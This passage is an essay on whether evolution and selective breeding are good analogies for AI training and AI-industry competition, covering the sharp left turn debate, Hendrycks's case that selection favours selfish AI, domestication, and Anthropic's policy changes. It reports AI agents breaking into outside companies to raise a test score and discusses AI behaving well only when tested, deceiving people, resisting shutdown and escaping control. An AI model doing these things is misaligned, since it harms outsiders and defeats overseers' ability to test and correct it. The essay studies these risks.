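How much it counts depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation. Suppose you start with a 20% probability that intelligent systems generally make sudden jumps in ability, and that humans would certainly have made one if so. If there is no such tendency, the loss of learning at death might still have produced the human jump:

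| Chance that the loss of learning alone would have produced the jump | Probability of a general tendency, given the jump |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 30% | 45% |

Pope's title is correct only in the first row, which requires certainty about prehistoric events that nobody understands very well. So Mowshowitz is probably right that the human jump is some evidence, but someone who finds Pope's explanation 90% convincing in this sense should hardly change their forecast because of it.

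Pope didn't rule out a rapid rise in AI abilities by other routes. AIs might do AI research or gather new data to train on. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump and thought developers could study them first in existing systems. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expected none of the 88 combinations to go disastrously wrong, though he urged people to check. He was more worried about AIs choosing their own data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its design.

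Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble people improving other people's education, which is how Pope says humans made their jump. An AI that could do a researcher's job, running fast and in many copies, might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He also points out that Pope's techniques and advances all come from systems of roughly similar ability, so their compatibility is only slight evidence about much more capable systems. That seems fair, and it removes one reason for confidence, though it doesn't show that the techniques will fail.

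### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope left out part of how culture works. People have to pick out good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can judge, imperfectly, whether an idea makes sense.

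Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available AI systems couldn't yet do all of this to any significant extent. A model could identify a mistake during a conversation, but its permanent knowledge stayed the same. AI systems could already practise formal mathematics because computers can check the proofs, but Byrnes was also asking about subjects such as law, economics and military strategy, where no program can mark the answers.

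What a model works out in one conversation is usually lost unless somebody saves it, which resembles the loss Pope described in evolution. AI's loss is probably much smaller, because developers already put enormous resources into training and can use records of a model's work to train the next one. An AI that kept its own lessons would improve faster, but it wouldn't suddenly have a billion times more learning to draw on.

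Byrnes's argument doesn't require the change to be sudden, and he thinks it would probably be more gradual than a single training run. He is mainly concerned that, after the change, an AI that keeps making discoveries will keep giving itself options that its developers never tested.

Pope and Beren Millidge have argued that human preferences can guide an AI even then. As Byrnes summarises their argument, people usually know what they want to happen long before they know how to achieve it. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to technologies nobody has invented yet. Byrnes agrees, provided the AI is still motivated to follow those preferences after its understanding of the world has changed many times. Neither side can demonstrate this from human history, because evolution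 never gave people a detailed account of what it "wanted".

### Genomes, brains and network weights

Pope's reply depends on treating gradient descent as closer to learning within a life than to natural selection. Rough figures support him on some points:

| | Natural selection | Learning within a life | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome: under 1 gigabyte | Brain connections: over 100 trillion in the neocortex | Network weights: 175 billion in one large model |
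| How often | Once per generation, or about every 20 years | At least twice a second, on Pope's estimate | After each batch of examples |
| Feedback | Surviving offspring | Pleasure, pain and surprise | An error for every token, or a score for a whole answer |
| Who can correct it | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner | Developers |

The figures for the genome and the brain come from Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). The network is the larger of the two models in the comparison of human ratings that UT Austin cites. If each connection in the neocortex stored just one bit, the total would be 12,500 gigabytes, far too much for a genome to specify. Byrnes later cautioned that the number of connections doesn't measure how much a brain stores, since connections in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thinks almost everything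 an adult knows comes from learning.

That fits Pope's point that natural selection couldn't give people their goals directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a recent LessWrong post, concludes that evolution's failure to give people an abstract goal is very weak evidence about AI. That failure would be a reasonable warning if developers could choose only a network's design and a few training settings, but they can also adjust the "brain" itself.

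Gradient descent also gets far more detailed feedback than natural selection does. An animal's entire life affects selection mainly through how many offspring it leaves and how much it helps its relatives. A network that reads 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 separate errors to learn from.

The difference is smaller when developers train a model on long tasks. A model might write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and then get a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether training on very long chains of reasoning makes evolution a decent analogy after all. Another replied that training can still use what the model wrote along the way, whereas evolution can't put an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one task to the next.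 The second commenter expected developers to move away from reasoning in human language, because it isn't the best medium for every problem. That would make individual steps harder to reward or correct.

Detailed feedback is useful only if it measures the right thing. If raters give higher scores to answers that flatter them, gradient descent can efficiently train a model to flatter. Developers can stop training, change the data or the rewards, and look up the value of every weight, but a list of 175 billion numbers doesn't by itself show what the model has learned. Like Ofria with the digital organisms, they can fix only the problems they notice.

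Some differences between natural selection and gradient descent make AI less likely to value what humans want. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attributes human love and friendship to features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. Our ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in small groups of hunter-gatherers, while current AI systems imitate text and solve artificial problems. Anyone who rejects the evolutionary analogy because the processes differ can't then assume that AI will develop kindness the way humans did.

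### What evolution corresponds to

People who compare AI with evolution often disagree because they match up the parts differently:

| In human history | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers revising their methods between models |
| The genome | The network's weights | The training program, including its rewards |
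| Learning within a life | What a model works out during a task | Gradient descent |
| An adult's goals | What the model pursues during a task | What the trained model pursues |

If evolution is like training, contraception is still an example of how a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. A sudden jump in ability would also require models to learn a lot during tasks and then start retaining it, so the analogy alone doesn't imply one. Developers would have reason to watch for such retention, because a system that accumulates its own lessons could change its behaviour after testing even if its weights stayed the same.

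If evolution is like AI research, the rise of culture has already happened in AI. Models learn from human writing, and developers build on one another's methods, so there is no reason to expect a single training run to repeat the jump in human abilities that came with culture. (The post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares developers to animal breeders.) But the people who design a learner's rewards may not get the goals they intended.

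Byrnes illustrates this with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and an interest in new places. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. The drives she designed all still work, but she would never have predicted the results.

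Byrnes concludes from the story that Ev would be surprised. AI developers might be equally surprised by a system that learns for a long time and invents things they hadn't thought of. Byrnes doesn't think it makes sense to ask whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and we can give her any deeper aims we like.

Ev also left humans alone for 100,000 years, but developers don't have to leave AI alone. Byrnes calls this an important difference but doubts that close supervision will last, because a company that wants an AI chief executive will want it to handle new problems in new fields, and nobody can fully test that beforehand. One commenter was more hopeful because AI models train on millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy, which give much more detailed guidance than a handful of drives. Byrnes answered that this is evidence about existing systems,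 which haven't yet been through the change that concerns him. His prediction is therefore about as hard to check in advance as Soares's.

### Why engineers might not copy evolution

In his 2021 post, Byrnes argued that people probably wouldn't create human-level AI through anything like evolution. By that he meant an automatic search that does most of the designing, produces a learner whose workings people don't understand, and isn't needed once that learner is running. Human evolution fits this description, including the last part, since people can answer a hard question without first producing several generations of descendants.

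Engineers rarely work this way. The Wright brothers studied birds, but they designed their aeroplane themselves. People also designed the learning algorithms that AI researchers use, apart from some adjustable settings. Byrnes thinks automatic search is best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers, which can label thousands of pictures a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles and take a long time to test. If each candidate needs three months to learn about the world, a project that tests them one at a time gets through 40 in ten years. If it finds out only whether each one beat the last, it gets 40 bits of information, which is far too little to invent a new kind of learner from scratch.

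Such a search would probably also produce slow programs. A neural network might sort a list by multiplying huge tables of numbers, when a few lines of ordinary code could do it much faster.

Language models fit only part of Byrnes's argument. People designed their learning algorithm, as he expected. But gradient descent produced their abilities, which people understand poorly, and the finished models usually work with fixed weights. Byrnes thought the most likely weak point in his case was this route, in which a model starts with a lot of knowledge and extends it by itself. He doubted it would get far, partly because a model that already knows the answers gets less practice at finding things out. The progress of language models since 2021 makes that doubt less convincing. His argument is still a reason not to expect AI companies to repeat evolution, but it doesn't guarantee they will understand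 what they build.

### Values learned within one life

If gradient descent is like learning within a lifetime, the best human evidence comes from individual people. In 2022 Pope and Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, proposed that AI researchers study how people come to care about particular things. When someone loves dogs, some process in their brain produced that love, and researchers can try to identify it. They can also compare billions of people with different upbringings, whereas the human species evolved only once. When thinking about how training shapes values, Pope gave evidence from individual learning about 60% of the weight and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI. He also considered being more informative than evolution "a stupidly low bar", so even his case for studying people was modest.

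This also changes what contraception illustrates. In Soares's version, human minds developed in the ancestral environment and then misbehaved in a new one, like an AI that behaves well until developers release it. Pope objects that each modern person learns afresh in the modern world, so he sees ancient and modern people as separate training runs that gave different results because they used different data. Mowshowitz didn't find this reassuring, since if a learner's values depend so much on the details of its training, training more capable systems on new data in new ways may keep producing values people didn't expect.

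Individual people don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward, either. Byrnes knows that cocaine is rewarding but doesn't want any. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. This should worry developers who hope that an AI will want exactly what they reward, but encourage anyone who hopes that an AI could learn to care about people and keep caring when it had an easier way to get its reward. The evidence over many generations is less encouraging because, as Byrnes observes, societies keep inventing things that satisfy people's drives more directly, from ice cream to fentanyl.

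The effect of upbringing also depends on what a learner finds rewarding to begin with. A snake with human intelligence that grew up in a human family would probably not acquire human values. Language models learn from human writing without having human drives, so developers need rewards that can partly replace the drives that shape children's values. Most people also learn to be kind among others who are about as powerful as they are, and their treatment of farm animals suggests that kindness may not extend reliably to the weak. Some people do care deeply about animals, though, and Turner and Pope's approach would be to find out how they come to care.

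None of these comparisons should count for much where researchers can observe AI directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war casualties. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which is a sensible starting point for guessing the casualties of the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of a war already in progress that way while ignoring reports from the front. Soares and Byrnes would reply that the most relevant evidence about AI doesn't exist yet, because the sharp left turn hasn't happened.

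## Competing AI companies and selection for selfish AI

Even if gradient descent had nothing in common with evolution, companies would still copy some AI systems and abandon others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is natural selection in the literal sense, and that it will favour systems with little regard for people. His argument has four steps:

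1. AI systems differ, pass on their features and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition among companies and armies largely settles which systems spread.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the exceptions found in nature don't extend to how AIs would treat humans.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore come to disregard human interests.

Hendrycks thinks this is likely but not certain. He describes a fictional company, OpenMind (not Soares's fictional company of the same name), that discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it cheaply and dominates the market. If its researchers were trustworthy, their intentions would shape nearly all advanced AI, and there would be little variation for selection to act on. He considers this scenario highly improbable because he expects many developers and many different systems.

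### Web browsers, companies and armies

Hendrycks illustrates the first step with web browsers. Microsoft once required Internet Explorer for certain websites and stopped people from removing it, but users left anyway as it became slow and insecure. Microsoft now promotes a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread to a rival's product without biological reproduction.

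AI systems can pass on their features in similar ways. A company can copy a model, modify it for a new purpose, or train another model to imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data. Systems also vary because customers want different things from them, as a bank and an army do. Some systems are adopted much more widely than others.

This step seems sound, but it doesn't establish much, because Hendrycks's list of things that evolve includes car designs, languages and musical genres, which nobody expects to take control from humans. He thinks AI agents are different because they can act in the world, might eventually manage without people, and could compete with us for the same work and resources. He also says that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense the selection will be.

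Competition between companies makes selection among AIs intense. Hendrycks's *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical chief executive who starts by letting an AI draft emails. The AI does well, so the executive gives it the whole inbox, then access to bank accounts, then open-ended instructions such as planning a marketing campaign. The executive supervises it less because it goes months without a mistake. In this scenario, companies that restrict their AIs more tightly fall behind. Some less responsible companies change the instruction "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives their AIs more options.

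An army might accept much greater risks. Hendrycks imagines commanders who are certain they will lose unless they give their AIs more autonomy, and who put the chance of losing control of those AIs at 10%. That risk seems worth taking to someone who regards defeat as the end of everything. But if the other side reasons the same way, neither gains an advantage, and the chance that at least one side loses control is 19% (1 − 0.9²), assuming the two risks are independent.

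Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI less safe. People could inspect the rules that the chess program Deep Blue followed. AlphaZero, a later program, learned by playing against itself and was much stronger, but its decisions were harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

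This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence about safety as a whole, since Deep Blue was safe mostly because it could only play chess.

### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks uses "selfish" much as biologists do, to describe behaviour whether or not it is intentional. One of his examples is an AI that helps people develop AIs that perform better but are harder to interpret.

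Suppose two AI assistants each propose a design for a company's next model. The first design solves 90% of the test problems, and engineers can trace how it reaches its answers. The second solves 93%, but engineers can't trace how. The company builds the second and trains later assistants on its output, so features of that design spread and the engineers understand their products a little less. This reduces human oversight even though nobody intended it, and the assistant that proposed the design may have no concept of oversight.

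Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. By that standard, a popular dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter is selfish too. This broad definition makes it easier to accept that selection will favour selfish AI, but harder to conclude that selfish AI would be catastrophic, because many successful products put people out of work without threatening anyone's survival. The argument for catastrophe depends on selection favouring more dangerous traits, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

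Hendrycks argues that competition between AI companies selects for selfish AI. If one AI is easy to switch off and another is deeply embedded in a company's daily operations, the second is more likely to be running next year, even if neither wants anything. Old payroll software survives in offices for much the same reason. He adds that an AI that only seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful, if its users can't tell the difference.

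He doubts that the usual sources of altruism would help. Like Berglas, he thinks kinship would lead AIs to favour other AIs, and that reciprocity would last only while humans had something to offer. He also thinks the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral requires three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that AIs acting on those truths would be good for humans, and that AIs would in fact act on them. If each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be only 34%. That is too low to rely on, though AIs could also turn out well for other reasons, such as good training.

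### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks proposes several layers of protection, because he expects each one to have holes:

- **Better objectives.** Developers could train an AI to simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote, so that no single theory goes to an extreme.
- **An artificial conscience.** A separate module would examine the actions an AI is considering and block the immoral ones, including when nobody is watching.
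- **Inspection.** Researchers, helped by other neural networks, would search inside a model for signs of deception or harmful plans.
- **An AI "Leviathan".** Many AIs would band together, with human help, against any AI that tried to seize power. This fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined, or if the group turns against humans.
- **Regulation.** Governments would approve AI systems before use, as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft.

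The inspection and conscience proposals respond to Hendrycks's fear that an AI could behave well only when it detects a test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. Similarly, Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road.

Each safeguard is also subject to competitive pressure. If a conscience makes an AI less profitable, companies that leave it out will grow faster. Hendrycks recognises this problem and ends by urging companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. He also recommends more safety research and asks people not to grant AIs rights for the next several decades, since rights would make it harder to remove dangerous AIs.

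### Selection with somebody choosing

*The Selfish Machine* disputes the step from selection to selfishness, but Boudry and Friederich don't dismiss the Darwinian worry in general. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a later article by one of them, calls it strange that writers on AI risk have neglected selection, which is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. The argument from instrumental convergence, by contrast, depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related.

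Their objection is that Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection". He starts with Lewontin's conditions, which can hold whether or not anyone chooses which individuals reproduce. He then relies on the observation that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, but that observation comes mainly from blind selection, where nobody makes that choice. Human control over reproduction can produce the opposite, as it did in many breeds of dog and in Muir's hens, which became gentler even though they met all of Lewontin's conditions.

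Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix, where he argues that the people who appear to be in charge often have little real choice because they have to select whatever keeps them competitive. He would call it natural selection when a manager picks the most profitable AI to avoid bankruptcy, and on this view nearly all industrial AI development already works that way.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on economics instead of biology. We can no longer infer from biology that AIs will be selfish, because a market may reward quite different traits from those that help animals reproduce. A lion that kills a rival's cubs has more cubs of its own, but an AI that harms its customers might lose them. Hendrycks has to show that the traits that keep companies competitive also endanger people.

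Boudry and Friederich also consider AIs that understand how people select them and hide their selfishness. They object that an AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. The objection is right about deliberate deception, but Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test without any motive, and a company that chooses carefully among its models may likewise miss anything it doesn't measure.

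### Aeroplanes, reactors and who gets hurt

Market competition doesn't always favor dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Crashes damage an airline's reputation and can ruin the company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Similarly, critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of electricity, even counting accidents.

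Hendrycks also uses the example of aviation. He reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years, and credits regulation. So the two sides agree that a competitive industry can become safer, but disagree about whether AI resembles aviation closely enough for the comparison to hold.

One way to compare industries is to ask what buyers reward, whether they can see the harm and who suffers it:

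| Product | What buyers reward | Can buyers see the harm? | Who bears most of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Price, convenience and safety | Yes, crashes are public | Passengers and crew |
| Nuclear electricity | Price and reliability | Seldom before an accident | Workers and people living nearby |
| Social media feeds | Content that holds their attention | Slowly and unclearly | Users |
| AI agents | Completed tasks | Sometimes | Users and outsiders |

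Airlines are the most favourable case, because the people who buy the tickets also fly in the planes. Electricity customers usually can't tell which power station supplied them, and most live far from any reactor. The safety record of nuclear power is therefore better evidence for strict regulation than for consumer choice. Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition needn't erode safety if consumers, regulators and courts all push for it.

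Hendrycks's best example is social media feeds. He argues that platforms keep and improve the algorithms that hook users and drop the rest, so platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose out. In this case, people's own choices select for something that can harm them. He doesn't measure how much more successful the addictive algorithms are, but the mechanism is plausible.

AI agents fall somewhere between these cases. A customer will soon notice if a coding agent deletes the wrong files, and may switch to another supplier. But agents can also harm outsiders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Neither victim could have protected itself by choosing a different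 AI supplier.

Boudry and Friederich concede two further differences between nuclear reactors and AI. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while general-purpose AI could cause harm in a huge number of ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand large neural networks. *The Selfish Machine* replies that poor understanding doesn't make selection favour selfishness, and that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. This is correct, but as the potatoes show, something can be harmful without being selfish.

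### A safety feature that costs 5% of sales

Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI subscriptions a year and spends half of that running the model. It could add a safety feature that makes the product refuse some requests, which would lower sales by 5%. The feature would also cut the annual chance of an accident that does $200 million of harm to outsiders from 4% to 1%. Customers can't tell whether a product has the feature.

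The expected harm is $8 million a year without the feature and $2 million with it, so the feature prevents $6 million of harm for $2.5 million in lost profit. Whether the company benefits depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for:

| Expected yearly profit, in millions | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50.0 | $47.5 |
| Full liability | $42.0 | $45.5 |
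| Liability, but the company can pay only $60 million | $47.6 | $46.9 |

With no liability, the less safe company earns more and can spend the difference on growth. Full liability reverses this, even though customers know no more than before. In the last row, the law is just as strict, but the company would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage, so leaving out the feature is more profitable again. Adding the feature is profitable only if the company expects to pay at least $83 million after an accident (2.5 ÷ 0.03).

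Hendrycks's prediction fits the first and last rows, and Boudry and Friederich's fits the middle one. The last row is the most worrying for advanced AI, because the damages from the worst accidents could far exceed what any company owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Another problem is that accidents are rare. Even under full liability, a company that leaves out the feature has a 66% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.96¹⁰). Throughout those years its accounts would look better than its careful rival's, and other companies might copy it. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk, since the careless company would then pay roughly $8 million every year and the careful one $2 million. Inspections before release would also help, because they don't require waiting for an accident.

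The example shows when a market favours a less safe product, but not that it favours an AI with selfish motives. The missing safety feature might be a filter on questions about poisons. The example would support Hendrycks's more alarming conclusion only if the profitable design were one that deceives people, gathers power or resists correction.

### A broken pledge and a delayed model

Recent decisions at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer evidence on both sides. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

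Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The company argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would decide how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

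The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals are well protected, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Hendrycks worries about most. In other cases, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

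This is direct evidence from the company itself that competition weakened its safety commitment, but not that the models became less safe. Anthropic described the situation it feared as one that hadn't yet arisen. Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on inconclusive tests for whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone.

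According to the same announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Companies can copy one another's precautions as well as dangerous features, which Hendrycks says can spread through imitation. Anthropic says the safeguards it had introduced by then were manageable, but it expected later ones to be much harder.

The best recent example of restraint came nine months later, on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved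 more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to work such as alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the pause could use up nearly half of a typical lead. So a company under intense competition could still choose safety even at a real competitive disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers can only select whatever is most competitive.

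Hendrycks could accept all of this, because he never denied that some developers would act responsibly. He expects them to lose ground to less responsible competitors. The delay will be stronger evidence against his prediction if Anthropic keeps its market position or if its rivals adopt similar delays. If customers and investors move to companies that didn't wait, the outcome will look more like what he predicted.

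## Dogs, farm foxes and AI under human selection

Companies and their customers decide which AI systems get copied, much as a breeder decides which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich therefore suggest in *The Selfish Machine* that domestication may be a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. The best-known attempt to breed an animal for friendliness began in Siberia in 1959.

### The farm-fox experiment

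The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev noticed that many domestic animals have floppy ears, curled tails or patches of white fur, which are rare in their wild relatives. He suspected that all these traits followed from selection for tameness. To test this, he took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred them for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut worked with him from early on and continued the experiment after he died in 1985.

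Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes the procedure. The team didn't train the foxes and kept most of them in cages with little human contact, so that differences in tameness would come from their genes. Once a month, starting when a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months the team put each fox in a class:

- Class III foxes fled, or bit anyone who handled them.
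- Class II foxes let people pet them but weren't friendly.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined.
- "Domesticated elite" foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. The team had to add this class in the sixth generation.

In the 1990s, usually no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females were allowed to breed. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations, 70 to 80% of the foxes were elite. The experiment had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

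Breeders estimate how fast a trait will change with a simple equation:

*R = h²S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *h²* is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and *R* is how far their offspring exceed the old average. Trut's team found that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. If parents pass on all of that 35%, and breeders mate only the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females, *S* is about 1.73 standard deviations and *R* is about 0.61. The average pup would then be tamer than 73% of its parents' generation.

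At that speed, the elite share would have gone from 18% to over half in two generations, but after ten it was only 35%, probably in part because the team kept bringing in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding. Licking people's hands may also be less heritable than not biting them.

The tame foxes seem to have been calmer as well as less inclined to bite. After 12 generations, their resting levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations they had halved again. The team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between vixens that reacted differently to people. These experiments confirmed that the behaviour had a genetic basis, as Kukekova, Johnson and colleagues (2011) report in *Sequence comparison of prefrontal cortical brain transcriptome*.

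In 1970 the same institute began breeding a second line of foxes for aggression. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, explain that researchers wanted to preserve the trait because fur farms usually get rid of very aggressive foxes. The researchers chose parents by how close a person could come before the caged fox turned hostile and how fiercely it reacted. After more than 40 generations, those foxes avoid people and are aggressive when approached.

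The tame foxes' friendliness toward people also didn't always extend to other foxes. When Trut's team tested tame pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The team had selected foxes for how they treated people, whereas Muir selected hens partly for how they treated each other. AI systems selected for being pleasant to their users could similarly be much less pleasant to everyone else.

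### Where the foxes came from

Trut wrote that the foxes that founded Belyaev's experiment were already tamer than their wild relatives, because people had farmed foxes since the start of the twentieth century. Popular accounts often say instead that Belyaev turned wild animals into pets within a few generations. Even Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, later called the founders in effect a population of wild foxes.

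*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the animals further back, to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeding began in the 1880s. Canadian farmers chose foxes for both appearance and behaviour. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one of his foxes in his arms. In 1928, Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Researchers later tested the maternal DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment, and all of it came from Canadian foxes.

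This history makes the speed of the change less surprising, because Belyaev was selecting for friendliness that already existed in the stock. He had much less success with wild-caught river otters. Few bred in captivity, and the institute gave up.

It also weakens Belyaev's explanation of floppy ears and white patches. Several of these traits had appeared in Canada long before he began, and some were hardly more common in his tame foxes than in unselected ones:

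| Trait | Tame line | Unselected foxes | Seen earlier in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

The differences in white patches and curled tails look large, but both herds descended from few animals, so a gene could have become common in one of them by chance. Lord and colleagues also found no evidence that the tamest foxes in the tame line were the most likely to have these traits. The dispute continued in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), which defends a small core of traits that domestic animals share but agrees that there is little evidence that the genes for tameness cause the other traits.

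Lord and colleagues still accept the result that matters most for the comparison with AI, that the tame foxes differ from unselected ones in heritable ways, and they call the project a powerful study of behavioural genetics. Their criticism does suggest paying attention to what breeders start with. Language models resemble the farm foxes more than the otters, because they learn from text that already contains plenty of considerate behaviour for later training to reinforce. The text also contains plenty of hostility, which a different developer could reinforce instead.

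### Dogs bred to obey and dogs bred to fight

Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders," and they rely mainly on dogs to show it. People have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience. They often kill a dog that attacks a person, or at least stop it from breeding, so a gene for biting strangers spreads poorly. People bred other dogs to fight, and some of these, such as the American Bully XL, can endanger their own owners. Boudry and Friederich give no figures on dogs, but the two fox lines illustrate the same point under much better controlled conditions.

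Boudry and Friederich use the comparison with domestication to answer Hendrycks, who expects selection to make AI selfish. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems have so far met that criterion. People decided which models to train and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, which would put those traits at a disadvantage. They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expected systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply.

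As they point out, "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". If an army improves and copies whichever AI is best at killing, it completely controls the AI's reproduction, and the AI is as domesticated as a dog. The comparison therefore supports the forecast that selection will favour gentleness if the people in charge can recognise gentle systems and choose them.

The dog's history complicates the contrast between human and natural selection. Trut notes that biologists still argue over whether people domesticated wolves deliberately or wolves moved into a new niche near people by themselves. If the wolves moved in by themselves, natural selection favoured those that could tolerate humans. It could do so because living near people benefited the wolves, so this history gives no reason to expect tameness from an AI that gains nothing from people.

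### How Darwinian AI development is

Wild and farm fox populations both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions don't separate the two. Godfrey-Smith offered a finer classification in a 2009 book. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Populations in one region of the space are textbook cases of natural selection, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves but have no source of variation.

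Boudry and Friederich apply this to AI and emphasise three differences:

| | Wild foxes | Farm foxes | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where variation comes from | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | The same | Mostly engineers' decisions about design, data and training |
| Where traits come from | Two parents | Two parents | Earlier models, rivals' products and published research |
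| Who selects | Nobody | The breeder | Developers, customers and regulators |

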